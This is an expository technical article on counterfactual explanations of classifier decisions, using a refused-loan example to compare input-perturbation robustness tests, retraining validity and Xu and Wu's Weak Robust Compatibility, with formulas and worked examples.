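# Counterfactual explanations and the limits of input-perturbation robustness tests

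## Counterfactual explanations and the learning algorithm behind the classifier

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes a small change to a person's data that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, as part of an argument about European data protection law, and much later work has kept their example of a refused loan. For example, a bank might turn down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tell them that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this information without understanding how the bank's software works. This is a real advantage because even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues built to predict law students' grades has 941 adjustable numbers.

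Counterfactual explanations were proposed to help a person understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better answer next time. In the last use, now called recourse, the person treats the counterfactual as advice and acts on it.

### From a refused loan to a formula

The bank's decision comes from a classifier, a function h that takes a list of facts about an applicant and returns 1 for "approve" or 0 for "refuse". One can picture every possible applicant as a point in a space with one axis for each fact: income, size of the loan, length of the loan and so on. The classifier divides this space into a region of approvals and a region of refusals, and the surface between them is its decision boundary. The refused applicant sits at a point x, the factual instance. Any point x' on the other side of the boundary is a counterfactual for x. The nearest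 one is

C(h, x) = the point x' that minimises d(x, x'), subject to h(x') ≠ h(x)

where d measures how far apart two applicants are. The notation C(h, x) follows Xu and Wu (2024), in *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms*. A survey by Vidal and Ferry (2026), *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, gives the same definition but restricts the search to feasible points, because advice to become younger is no use to anyone.

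To find x' in practice, Wachter and colleagues use the fact that most classifiers first compute a score and only then turn it into a decision. Write the score as f_w(x), where w stands for the classifier's internal weights, and let y' be the score the applicant needs. The search then minimises

λ · (f_w(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

The first term penalises a candidate x' whose score misses the target, and the second penalises a candidate far from x. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the procedure raises it step by step until the score comes close enough to y'. For the distance, they suggest adding up the changes in each feature k after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), its typical distance from the median in the data:

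d(x, x') = Σ_k |x_k − x'_k| / MAD_k

If incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median, a rise of £15,000 counts as a distance of 1.5. Summing absolute differences also tends to favour counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to explain.

The counterfactual depends a good deal on how distance is measured. One student in the law school data had a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39.0, and the network predicted slightly above-average results. Wachter and colleagues asked what changes would bring the prediction down to the average. With plain squared distance, the grade average fell to 1.5 and the exam score barely changed. When they rescaled each feature by its spread, the counterfactual for the same student and network was a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.0.

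All of these calculations also hold the classifier's weights w fixed while the search varies x'.

### The procedure that produced the classifier

Training a classifier means choosing the weights w that make the fewest or smallest errors on a set of past cases with known outcomes, usually with a penalty that discourages extreme weights. A different set of past cases would have led to a different w, and a different random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, often would have too. In a neural network, the seed typically fixes the initial weights. Training a random forest, a classifier that takes a majority vote among many decision trees, involves chance in two ways. Each tree learns from its own random resample of the data, and each split in a tree considers only a random subset of the features (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2022, *Don't Explain Noise*).

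The learning algorithm, L, is this whole procedure, including its settings. It takes a training sample D and a seed s and returns a classifier:

h = L(D, s)

Xu and Wu define L as a function of the training sample alone. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, describe a learning process as a randomised function that yields a distribution of possible classifiers. The bank deploys one classifier drawn from that distribution.

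Two things can go wrong between L and h. The first is overfitting, where a classifier fits chance patterns in its training sample that do not hold for new data. Suppose the sample contains one borrower on £36,000 with an odd combination of debts who happened to repay. A very flexible classifier may create a small pocket of approval around that borrower, inside a region where most people default. An applicant near the pocket will receive it as the nearest counterfactual, because the search looks for the closest approval and cannot distinguish a pocket from the main region. Xu and Wu note that counterfactuals from an overfitted classifier may have limited value.

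The second is classifier variance: separate runs of the same learning algorithm disagree about the same person. Let p(x) be the share of retrained classifiers that approve x,

p(x) = Pr[ L(D, s)(x) = 1 ]

with the probability taken over fresh training samples and seeds. Where p(x) is near 0 or 1, it hardly matters which run the bank happened to deploy. Where it is near one half, the decision is close to a coin toss.

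Cooper and colleagues show how far p can range within one dataset. They fitted 100 logistic regressions, a simple and fairly rigid kind of classifier, to different subsamples of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. All 100 models agreed about one person but split evenly on another. The team also measured self-consistency, the chance that two separately trained models agree about a person, which for many runs is 1 − 2p(1 − p). For this they trained 101 random forests on the same dataset by bootstrapping, which means drawing new training sets from the existing one with replacement and is the usual substitute for collecting fresh samples. About half of the people in the test set scored below 0.7, which puts p between roughly 0.18 and 0.82. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, the lowest possible value.

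Overfitting and variance often occur together, because a classifier that fits accidental patterns in its training data will change when those patterns change. They are still different. A bank that refuses every applicant has a poor classifier with no variance. Accuracy figures can also miss variance entirely, because, as Vidal and Ferry stress, many models can often perform the same prediction task with nearly equal accuracy but make different decisions about individual people.

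### Retraining validity

Now put the two halves together. The bank computes x' = C(h, x) from the classifier it has today. By construction h approves x'. Retraining validity asks what other classifiers from the same learning algorithm would do with that same point:

R(x') = Pr[ L(D, s)(x') = 1 ]

R(x') is p evaluated at the counterfactual x'. The invalidation rate is 1 − R(x'), the share of retrained classifiers that reject x'. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) uses this term and defines it for neural networks that differ in such things as the random seed or a single training example.

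Suppose income is the only feature and today's classifier approves anyone on £45,000 or more. The nearest counterfactual for our applicant is then exactly £45,000. If the bank trains five more times and gets thresholds of £42,000, £44,000, £45,500, £46,000 and £48,000, two of the five new classifiers approve an income of £45,000, so R(x') is 0.4 and the invalidation rate is 0.6. All five approve £48,000, but the applicant would have to earn another £3,000. A search for the nearest counterfactual stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so the point it finds has no margin if the boundary moves. Vidal and Ferry give this as the reason why optimal counterfactuals are often unstable. Forel and colleagues suspect a worse problem, that the search may be drawn towards regions where equally good models disagree, because it selects an accidental approval close to x over a more reliable one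 further away.

R(x') differs from the classifier's own confidence, though the two are easy to confuse. A confidence score of 0.9 at x' is one model's output for one point. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, explicitly distinguish this score from their probability, which is the share of models in a specified collection that keep the decision. They estimate it by training a number of models and counting the approvals, and the bank can use the same models for every counterfactual it issues.

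The collection must be specified because "training again" can mean using a new seed on the old data, new data, or new settings, and R(x') can differ between them. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, therefore report each robustness figure with the family of changed classifiers it applies to. Unless stated otherwise, R(x') here refers to retraining on a fresh sample from the same population with a fresh seed.

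An applicant seeking recourse has a practical reason to care about classifiers that the bank never deployed, because raising one's income takes time and the lender may retrain in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues were careful to tie their advice to the current model. If the bank keeps h unchanged until the applicant returns, the applicant needs only h(x') = 1, and R(x') is irrelevant.

It is more debatable whether a counterfactual must hold for other classifiers in order to explain a decision. Since h made the decision, one can fairly say that a true statement about h explains it, whatever other classifiers would have done. Forel and colleagues argue that if the counterfactual disappears when the bank reruns the same procedure on the same data, it describes an artifact of chance and offers no meaningful interpretation. Both positions seem partly right, because the counterfactual is true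 of h but may not give a reason that the bank's data or lending experience would support. Someone who wants to contest a refusal will usually want a reason with that support.

### Four meanings of "robust"

Researchers call a counterfactual explanation robust if it still holds after some change, but they disagree about which change. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, sorts the literature into four kinds of robustness.

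| Kind of robustness | What varies | What stays fixed | What should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input changes | The factual instance x | The classifier h | The counterfactual, up to a small shift |
| Noisy execution | The point the person actually reaches, near x' | The classifier h and the advice x' | The approval |
| Model changes | The classifier, after an update | The factual instance x and the advice x' | The approval of x' |
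| Model multiplicity | Which of several equally good classifiers decides | The task, x and x' | The approval of x' by the chosen classifiers |

Input-perturbation robustness requires consistent advice for similar people. If a bank refuses two applicants whose incomes differ by a few pounds, they should not receive wildly different advice. This property concerns where the counterfactual lies, unlike the other three, which concern whether somebody approves it.

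Noisy execution is about the person's follow-through. Jiang and colleagues imagine advice to raise one's salary by £5,342.04, which nobody can hit to the penny, so points close to x' ought to earn approval as well. The classifier is still today's h. Local stability at the counterfactual is the corresponding property. (Confusingly, the survey uses "invalidation rate" for failures of this kind, where Black and colleagues mean failures after retraining.)

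The last two kinds involve other classifiers, and R(x') belongs with them. Under model changes, an updated classifier replaces h, for instance after retraining on new data, and the usual measure is the percentage of counterfactuals that remain valid. Multiplicity arises even without the passage of time or a shift in the data, because several models, possibly with different architectures, can have similar accuracy on the same task. A counterfactual x' is robust to multiplicity if it is also valid for models other than the one used to generate it. The survey acknowledges that the distinction between the two kinds is slight, and a bank that reruns its training with a new seed could count as either case.

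An explanation can be robust to one kind of change but not another. Jiang and colleagues cite a result that robustness to model changes and robustness to noisy execution are in general independent, even for linear models. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) makes the distinction most relevant here, between input tests, which vary the inputs but not the model, and model-change tests, which vary the model but not the inputs.

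Of the 35 methods built for counterfactuals that Jiang and colleagues tabulate, 5 address input changes, 18 model changes, 9 noisy execution and 3 multiplicity, although Xu and Wu describe perturbed inputs as the widely studied case. The input test is convenient because an auditor with access to h can change x slightly, recompute the counterfactual and measure how far it moved, without the training data or any retraining. In the toy case, the advice passes this test easily, since applicants on £30,000 and £30,100 are both told to reach £45,000. Yet three of the five other classifiers, whose thresholds are not part of the test, would refuse an applicant who followed that advice. This raises the question of what a test that varies only x can reveal about R(x'), which depends on the learning algorithm L.

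## What perturbing the input measures and what it cannot determine

Two common ways to score an input-perturbation test are to average how far the counterfactual moves over random perturbations of x and to search for the perturbation that moves it most.

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, take the average. Let x̃ be a noisy copy of x, drawn from a distribution p_ε(x) that the auditor chooses. Their score, which they call local instability, is

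E[ d( C(h, x), C(h, x̃) ) ], with x̃ drawn from p_ε(x)

and a low value is good. They consider three kinds of noise: Gaussian noise, uniform noise that never exceeds ε on any feature, and masking, which sets a few randomly chosen features to zero. Most of the work on input changes that Jiang and colleagues survey aims at this quantity. The expectation runs over x̃ only, and both counterfactuals come from the same h.

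The worst-case version comes from research on a different kind of explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, studied feature attributions, which give each feature a weight for its importance to a decision. For an explanation method g, they take the largest ratio between the change in the explanation and the change in the input:

max over x̃ within ε of x of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖ / ‖x − x̃‖

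This maximum usually has no formula, so they search for it with a limited number of trial inputs. They also offer an easier variant that compares x only with real neighbours in the test data, which suits datasets such as COMPAS, where most features are categories. In one example, an image classifier gave a photograph of a dog and an almost indistinguishable copy the same label, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet the attributions for the two images looked very different.

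Replacing g(x) with C(h, x) gives a test for counterfactuals. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) sets an upper limit, k, on the ratio. A method passes if, for every two inputs closer than ε that receive the same decision, the counterfactuals are at most k times as far apart as the inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no limit, because they think a reasonable value depends on the application, and use the ratio only to compare methods.

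### What the average score depends on

Artelt and colleagues work out their score exactly for linear classifiers, which approve an applicant when a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold. The decision boundary of such a classifier is a straight line, or a flat plane when there are more features. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual is the point where a perpendicular from x meets the boundary. If the applicant moves by δ, that point moves by

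δ − (w·δ) w

where w is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The subtracted term is the part of δ that points straight at the boundary, and the rest carries over unchanged to the counterfactual.

Squaring this movement and averaging over Gaussian noise gives the sum of the noise variances on all the features, minus the variance in the direction of w. If every feature has independent noise with variance 1 and there are n features, the score is

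n − 1

For uniform noise of at most ε, it is ε²(n − 1)/3. In both cases the result does not depend on the weights, so every linear classifier on the same features gets the same score. Artelt and colleagues interpret this as a "curse of dimensionality" because instability grows with the number of features, and they found the same growth for two non-linear classifiers on artificial data. More importantly here, the score gives no information about how anyone chose the weights.

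They also ran an experiment on three real datasets with three kinds of classifier: softmax regression (which has flat boundaries), decision trees, and a method that assigns each case to the class of the nearest prototype. They compared the closest counterfactual with a plausible one, meaning the closest point that resembles real members of the desired class, as judged by a minimum estimated density for that class. They then added noise with variance 1 to every feature. The table gives the median distance between the counterfactuals of the original and the noisy input, measured as the sum of absolute differences over the features.

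| Dataset | Features | Typical size of the noise | Softmax regression, closest / plausible | Decision tree, closest / plausible | Prototypes, closest / plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 10.16 / 1.87 | 9.25 / 2.42 | 9.95 / 1.74 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 24.04 / 22.48 | 24.05 / 23.11 | 23.34 / 21.42 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.71 / 48.78 | 56.56 / 49.40 | 57.66 / 49.46 |

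Plausible counterfactuals moved less in all nine comparisons, which is why the authors recommend them. The reduction in movement ranged from a factor of four to six on the wine data to between 4 and 8 per cent on the breast cancer data.

The third column gives the average total size of the noise, for comparison with the other columns. A Gaussian draw with variance 1 has an average absolute size of about 0.8, so noise on 13 features adds up to about 10.4. The closest counterfactuals moved by almost exactly this much, which means they moved along with the applicant, whichever classifier was used. Decision trees are known for changing shape when a few training cases change, and softmax regression is much steadier, but their scores on the breast cancer data are 24.05 and 24.04.

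The large improvement on the wine data probably also has a simple cause. A density requirement confines counterfactuals to the region where the desired class is common, so different inputs get similar counterfactuals. In the extreme case, a method that gives every refused loan applicant the same approved point (say, an income of £200,000 and no debts) has an instability of zero, the best possible score.

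### Perturbing the advice instead of the applicant

A different test is easily confused with this one because its name also contains the word "perturbation". Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, perturb x' instead of x. They consider someone who tries to follow the advice but has bad luck, such as a patient whose blood pressure responds poorly to treatment. Jiang and colleagues therefore classify this work under noisy execution.

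Advice usually involves changing only a few features, and Virgolin and Fracaros treat those features separately from the ones that should stay as they are. For the features to be changed, they consider setbacks, which push the person part of the way back towards x. If the advice is to earn £45,000, a setback might leave the applicant on £43,000. When x' is the nearest counterfactual, any setback leaves the person without approval, because they end up closer to x than x' is, and the search would have returned that point if the classifier approved it. But the person can always recover by continuing in the same direction, and the extra distance is the size of the setback. A search method can allow for this with little extra computation by adding the largest likely setback to each candidate's distance from x.

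Features that should stay the same are harder to protect. A rise in inflation may put a loan out of reach, and no applicant can bring inflation down again. It is also not enough to check the largest perturbation, because a general classifier may approve at both ends of a range and refuse in the middle. So Virgolin and Fracaros draw m random neighbours z₁, …, z_m of x' that differ from it only in these features, and compute the share that keep the desired decision:

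(1/m) · Σ_i 1[ h(z_i) = h(x') ]

The experiments used random forests and neural networks on five datasets, covering credit risk, income, house prices, factory productivity and reoffending. When the search ignored robustness, random perturbations could raise the total cost of reaching the counterfactual to between five and ten times the planned cost, and to more than a hundred times on the income data. Before any perturbation, the cost of counterfactuals chosen for robustness was between one and seven times that of ordinary ones. The ordinary search seldom matched the robust counterfactual by chance. On the income data with random forests it did so only 4 per cent of the time, although on the house price data the figure was 84 per cent.

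These results are useful to anyone who has to act on advice. However, they concern the classifier in use on the day the advice was issued, and h is fixed in all these calculations, just as it is when the auditor perturbs x.

### A false pass

Suppose there are two features, the applicant is at x = (0, 0), and one learning algorithm can produce either of two classifiers, depending on the seed. Classifier A approves when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, and classifier B approves when 1.6·x₁ + 0.2·x₂ ≥ 2.

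| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | (1, 1) | about (1.23, 0.15) |
| Movement of the counterfactual when x₁ rises by 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Movement of the counterfactual when x₂ rises by 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| The other classifier's sum at this counterfactual | 1.8, so B refuses | 1.38, so A refuses |

Both classifiers pass the input test, since no counterfactual moves further than the applicant did. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature, the average score, which is the expected squared movement, is 0.01 for both, as the formula above requires. The worst-case ratio is 1 for both, because a perturbation parallel to the boundary moves the counterfactual by the same distance. Yet each classifier rejects the other's counterfactual. If the learning algorithm returns A and B equally often, R(x') is one half for either piece of advice,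 so an applicant who follows it has an even chance of approval after the next training run.

Like these two, every linear classifier passes the test, even one with randomly chosen weights. The movement δ − (w·δ)w is the projection of δ onto the boundary, and projecting a vector onto a line or plane never lengthens it.

In this example, safer advice would require only slightly more change from the applicant. Both classifiers approve the point (1.15, 0.86), which is less than 2 per cent further from the applicant than A's counterfactual. But an auditor who has only classifier A has no reason to prefer this point to its mirror image (0.86, 1.15), which is equally far from the applicant but which B refuses.

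Classifiers with curved boundaries can also pass the robustness test. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that nearest counterfactuals change continuously with x whenever the approval region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The approval region of a linear classifier is convex, and so is a small round pocket of approval that an overfitted classifier might create around a single lucky borrower.

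The test gives especially good scores to pockets. If a round pocket has radius r and its centre is at distance D from the applicant, a small sideways move by the applicant shifts the nearest point of the pocket by r/D times that amount. With a radius of 0.1 and a distance of 1, the counterfactual moves by a tenth of the perturbation, whereas with a straight boundary facing the applicant it would move by the full amount. A smaller pocket therefore gets a better score, even though it is more likely to be an accident of the training sample. This holds as long as the perturbation is too small to make another part of the approval region the nearest one.

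### Why the deployed classifier does not settle R(x')

One might hope that a better test of h would close the gap. It cannot, and the reason does not depend on linear classifiers.

Imagine two learning algorithms. The first returns h whatever the sample and the seed. The second returns h half of the time and, the other half, a very different classifier h' that refuses x'. A bank has used one of these algorithms and happened to get h. Now let T(h, x) be any number that an auditor can compute from h and x: the average movement, the worst-case ratio, the confidence at x', or something nobody has thought of yet. T has the same value in both cases because h is the same. The retraining validity is not the same:

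first algorithm: R(x') = 1

second algorithm: R(x') = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

If the second algorithm returns h with probability q instead of one half, then R(x') = q, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. A complete copy of the weights would not help the auditor. The argument also applies to checks of local stability at the counterfactual, such as the one in RobX, which *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes as querying the model at artificial neighbours of x'.

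Real training does not switch at random between unrelated classifiers. Two runs on similar data usually agree about most people, so h should be some guide to what the next run will produce. But using h this way relies on an assumption about L, and the auditor needs evidence for that assumption from a source other than h.

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, show how much depends on the assumption. They prove that, for any classifier and any counterfactual, one can build a similar classifier that refuses that counterfactual. The construction keeps the old scores almost everywhere and reverses them at or around x'. They also prove a guarantee, but only for what they call naturally occurring model change, which has to meet three conditions:

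- At every point, the new model's score equals the old model's score on average.
- No model's score changes faster than a fixed rate γ as one moves through the space of applicants.
- The new score varies little in places where real data lie.

For a counterfactual x', they draw k random points x_i around it and compute

S(x') = average over i of [ f(x_i) − γ · ‖x' − x_i‖ ]

where f is the old model's score. S(x') is high when the old model gives high scores throughout the neighbourhood. Under their conditions, the new model's score at x' is at least S(x') − ε with a probability of at least

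1 − exp( −kε² / (8(γ_m + γ)²σ²) )

where γ_m is the old model's own maximum rate of change and σ is the spread of the random points. If S(x') − ε is above the approval threshold, the advice will probably survive.

S(x') doesn't contradict the argument about T, even though it uses only the old model (apart from γ, which has to hold for the new models too), because the theorem's conditions describe L. These conditions are also quite demanding. The first fails for A and B, since the average score of a retrained model lies halfway between the two and matches neither. More generally, if the deployed model is just one more draw from the learning algorithm, the first condition can hold for every possible draw only if all the draws give the same scores. The theorem also requires any new model's average score around x' to stay within a small margin of the old model's, which already assumes much of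 what an applicant would like to know about retraining.

The guarantee still has some value, because some learning algorithms may come close to meeting the conditions and some assumptions are easier to defend than others. For instance, the trees in a random forest are repeated draws from one random procedure, so their votes give some information about how further draws would vote. But some assumption is necessary because no counterfactual can withstand arbitrarily large changes to the model, as Stępka and colleagues point out.

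The other option is to vary the classifier as well as the input. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) extends the expectation of Artelt and colleagues by letting the second counterfactual come from a model retrained on data from the same distribution. In the example of A and B, moving x₁ by 0.1 shifts A's counterfactual by 0.07, while replacing A with B shifts it by 0.88. The extended score still measures how far the advice moves, but an applicant who has already acted on the old advice would rather know whether the new classifier would approve them. The auditor can answer both questions with the same retrained models.

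### A false alarm

A counterfactual can also fail the test when nothing is wrong with it. Suppose there is one feature and approval requires |x| ≥ 1, so both very low and very high values are acceptable. Suppose also that this rule is correct and the learning algorithm always finds it. The nearest counterfactual is 1 for an applicant at 0.01 and −1 for an applicant at −0.01. The inputs differ by 0.02 and the counterfactuals by 2, a ratio of 100, and moving both applicants closer to zero makes the ratio arbitrarily large. Yet R(x') is 1 for both counterfactuals.

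Artelt and colleagues prove a general bound that allows for such jumps. If a perturbation is no larger than ε, the new counterfactual lies within 2ε + 2‖x − x'‖ of the old one, where x is the original applicant and x' is the old counterfactual. The old counterfactual is still available to the perturbed applicant and is at most ε + ‖x − x'‖ away, so the new one can't be further away than that. Adding these two distances gives the bound. Here the bound is 2.02, so the actual jump is nearly as large as possible.

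The average and the worst-case score can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. If an applicant is at 0.05 and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, a perturbation almost never crosses zero, and the average movement is negligible. A worst-case search that can move the applicant by up to 0.1 will find a point just below zero and produce a ratio of about 40.

A similar problem arises with more features. If the refused region is a disc, an applicant near the centre is almost equally far from approved points in every direction, so a tiny change in the applicant's features can change which one is nearest. Leofante and Potyka use this case to show that a method that returns only the nearest counterfactual can't pass their robustness test for any choice of ε and k.

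A better method would not avoid the problem either, as Fokkema and colleagues prove. Under the rule |x| ≥ 1, if nobody can change their feature by more than 1.2, applicants below −0.2 can reach approval only by moving down, and applicants above 0.2 only by moving up. The advice can be written as a signed change, negative for down and positive for up. If it varies continuously from one applicant to the next, it must be zero somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The applicant at that point is refused and told to change nothing, even though moving in either direction could lead to approval. Any continuous method for this problem therefore fails at least one applicant who could have been helped. Fokkema and colleagues show that, for each of a wide range of definitions of useful advice, some continuous classifier creates this conflict. They expect it to be common in practice, since adding one quadratic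 term to a linear model can be enough to cause it. Where continuity and useful advice conflict, they think useful advice should come first, which seems right for anyone seeking recourse.

One response is to return several counterfactuals. If both applicants near zero are told that they can move to 1 or to −1, the jump disappears. Leofante and Potyka prove that a method which lists every counterfactual within a tolerance ε of the nearest distance will keep the nearest one on the list when the applicant moves by less than ε/2. The full list may be infinite, so they select a small, varied subset. The other response is to compare the distances to the counterfactuals instead of their locations, as Xu and Wu do in their definition of Weak Robust Compatibility. Both applicants are 0.99 from approval, though in opposite directions.

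### What the test is good for

The input test suits questions about how a bank treats its applicants today. Artelt and colleagues describe a lender that refuses two people with similar finances. It tells one that a small rise in monthly income would be enough, and the other that they need a large rise and several other changes. Artelt and colleagues regard this as a form of individual unfairness, the failure to treat similar people similarly, and their score as a measure of it. An applicant who makes this complaint is objecting to their treatment under h, so holding h fixed is appropriate.

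The complaint may point to a fault in the search. Let D(x) be the distance from x to its nearest counterfactual. Leofante and Potyka prove that, for two inputs with the same decision,

D(x) ≤ ‖x − x̃‖ + D(x̃)

since one way to get from x to an approval is to go to x̃ first and then follow the advice given there. In terms of the loan, if two refused applicants differ only by £100 of income, and distance is measured in pounds of income, their true costs of approval can't differ by more than £100. When their advice differs by thousands, the search has missed a nearer counterfactual for one of them, or the bank has imposed some further requirement such as plausibility. Many practical search methods are approximate or start from random points, so faults of this kind are a real possibility. Linear classifiers offer a convenient check, because an exact search for the nearest point scores n − 1 under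 unit Gaussian noise, and anything above that comes from the search itself.

A difference in the kind of advice is harder to judge. Telling one applicant to raise their income and a near-twin to pay off a debt may be fair if both are about equally hard. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that how much stability to expect from an explanation should depend on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want the explanation to include the model's erratic behaviour, but someone using the model to understand the phenomenon it predicts needs that behaviour left out, and should perhaps demand an explanation more stable than the model.

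Perturbations can also help expose deliberate manipulation. Jiang and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that a neural network can be trained so that one group can always obtain approval with smaller changes than a protected group. Virgolin and Fracaros explain that the designer trains the network together with a small perturbation which, when added to the data of people in the favoured group, makes their counterfactuals require much smaller changes. The manipulation relies on search methods that follow the slope of the score and can stop far from the nearest approval. It would not work with an exact search, because the inequality above prevents a small perturbation from greatly changing the distance to the nearest approval. Random noise may well miss the designer's perturbation, so an auditor who suspects manipulation has more reason to use the worst-case search than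 the average.

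## Weak Robust Compatibility, a definition that names the learning algorithm

Xu and Wu see the false alarm as a reason to redefine robustness. They argue that input-perturbation tests are sometimes biased because they ignore the effect of the learning algorithm. In the usual test, a jump in the advice counts against the search method, even though the cause may be the shape of the decision boundary, which training produced. Xu and Wu credit this concern to Thibault Laugel and colleagues.

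### Comparing distances instead of locations

Xu and Wu call the distance from x to its counterfactual "explanatory strength". This is D(x) = d(x, C(h, x)) from the previous section. The term is a little misleading, since a large value only means that the applicant has a lot to change.

They first write the usual input test as an integral, which they call Strong Robust Compatibility (SRC). Let h_T = L(D_T) be the classifier trained on a sample D_T of size T, and let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around x. Then

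SRC_x = ∫ d( C(h_T, x), C(h_T, y) ) · φ( d(x, y) ) dy, over all y in B(x, r)

The weight φ is a positive function that decreases with distance, so close neighbours count for more. With φ(t) = 1/t, the integral adds up the same ratios of movement that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola maximise. Weak Robust Compatibility (WRC) replaces the distance between the two counterfactuals with the difference between the two explanatory strengths:

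WRC_x = ∫ | D(x) − D(y) | · φ( d(x, y) ) dy, over all y in B(x, r)

For both measures, a low value is good.

A bent decision boundary shows the difference between SRC and WRC. Suppose a classifier approves the point (x₁, x₂) when x₂ ≤ |x₁|, so that the refused region is V-shaped. Applicants at (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1) are 0.02 apart, but their nearest counterfactuals, (0.505, 0.505) and (−0.505, 0.505), are 1.01 apart. This pair adds a ratio of about 50 to SRC but nothing to WRC, because both applicants are the same distance, 0.70, from approval.

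This is an improvement for testing whether a bank demands similar amounts of change from similar people. However, WRC can be stricter than SRC, penalising even the most consistent advice possible. The bank that looks only at income tells every refused applicant to reach £45,000. This advice never changes, so the bank's SRC is zero. But each extra pound of income brings an applicant exactly one pound closer to approval, which gives the bank the highest WRC possible with an exact search.

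Whether WRC takes account of the learning algorithm L is also less clear than its notation suggests. Xu and Wu regard SRC as a property of L as well as of the search method, because L determines the boundary of h_T. By that reasoning, the input tests they criticise are also about the learning algorithm, since every classifier comes from one. Both integrals depend on L only through the single classifier it produced. An auditor can compute WRC from h and x, and no number computed from h and x determines R(x').

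### The same ceiling for every classifier

One can show quite directly how little WRC depends on the classifier. Leofante and Potyka's inequality gives D(x) ≤ d(x, y) + D(y) for two people with the same decision. Swapping x and y gives D(y) ≤ d(x, y) + D(x), and together these mean that

| D(x) − D(y) | ≤ d(x, y)

If the classifier approves one person and refuses the other, each is a counterfactual for the other. Both explanatory strengths are then at most d(x, y), so their difference is too. The bound therefore holds for any two people and any classifier, as long as the search finds the nearest counterfactual.

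Putting the bound into the integral gives

WRC_x ≤ ∫ d(x, y) · φ( d(x, y) ) dy, over all y in B(x, r)

The right-hand side of the bound does not depend on the classifier. With φ(t) = 1/t, it is the volume of the ball. The same upper bound therefore applies to a network that has memorised its training data and to the best possible classifier, so a WRC below this bound is no evidence against overfitting.

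With ordinary straight-line distance and a small ball, WRC values below the ceiling hardly differ between classifiers. If x has a single nearest counterfactual x', a small step changes the distance to approval by the part of the step that points towards or away from x'. Averaged over all directions, this part is a fraction of the step that depends only on the number of features, about 0.64 with two features and 0.18 with twenty. As the ball shrinks, WRC divided by the volume of the ball approaches this fraction for every classifier, except for applicants with two or more equally near counterfactuals, who make up a negligible part of the space.

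The linear classifiers A and B from the previous section each reject the other's counterfactual, yet with φ(t) = 1/t and a radius of 0.1, both have a WRC of 0.02 at the applicant's position. So does every other linear classifier whose boundary is more than 0.1 away from the applicant. A round pocket of approval, whether large or tiny, also has a WRC of very nearly 0.02.

Explanatory strength also leaves out the direction of the advice, which matters if the bank retrains. Suppose one training run produces a classifier that approves when 1.6·x₁ + 0.2·x₂ ≥ 2, and another produces one that approves when 0.2·x₁ + 1.6·x₂ ≥ 2. An applicant at (0, 0) is 1.24 from approval under both, so an auditor who compared explanatory strengths across the two runs would find no difference. But the advice is to raise x₁ under the first classifier and x₂ under the second, and an applicant who followed the advice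 from one would be rejected under the other.

### The WRC-Test

Xu and Wu also turn the definition into a procedure for choosing counterfactuals. Since nobody can compute the integral exactly, they draw k points y₁, …, y_k uniformly from the ball and add up

Σ_i | D(x) − D(y_i) | · φ( d(x, y_i) )

An input passes the WRC-Test if this sum is at most a threshold τ. The algorithm built on the test works as follows:

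1. Compute the sum at x. If it is at most τ, return the counterfactual of x.
2. Otherwise draw a random point near x from a Gaussian distribution, and draw again until the point lies within r of x.
3. Replace x with the new point and go back to step 1. After a maximum number of rounds, report that there is no robust counterfactual.

If Maria fails the test, the algorithm therefore gives her the counterfactual of a slightly different applicant, or of someone slightly different from that applicant. This may not harm her, because the classifier approves that counterfactual no matter who asked for it.

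T-Rex:I, the algorithm by Hamman and colleagues that inspired the WRC-Test, does the reverse by keeping the person fixed and moving the counterfactual. It uses a version of the stability score S(x') that doesn't require the unknown rate γ, and moves x' in small steps in the direction that raises this score fastest until the score reaches a threshold. This tends to move the counterfactual away from the boundary. The WRC-Test has no such tendency, because an exact search returns a point on the boundary whichever neighbour it starts from.

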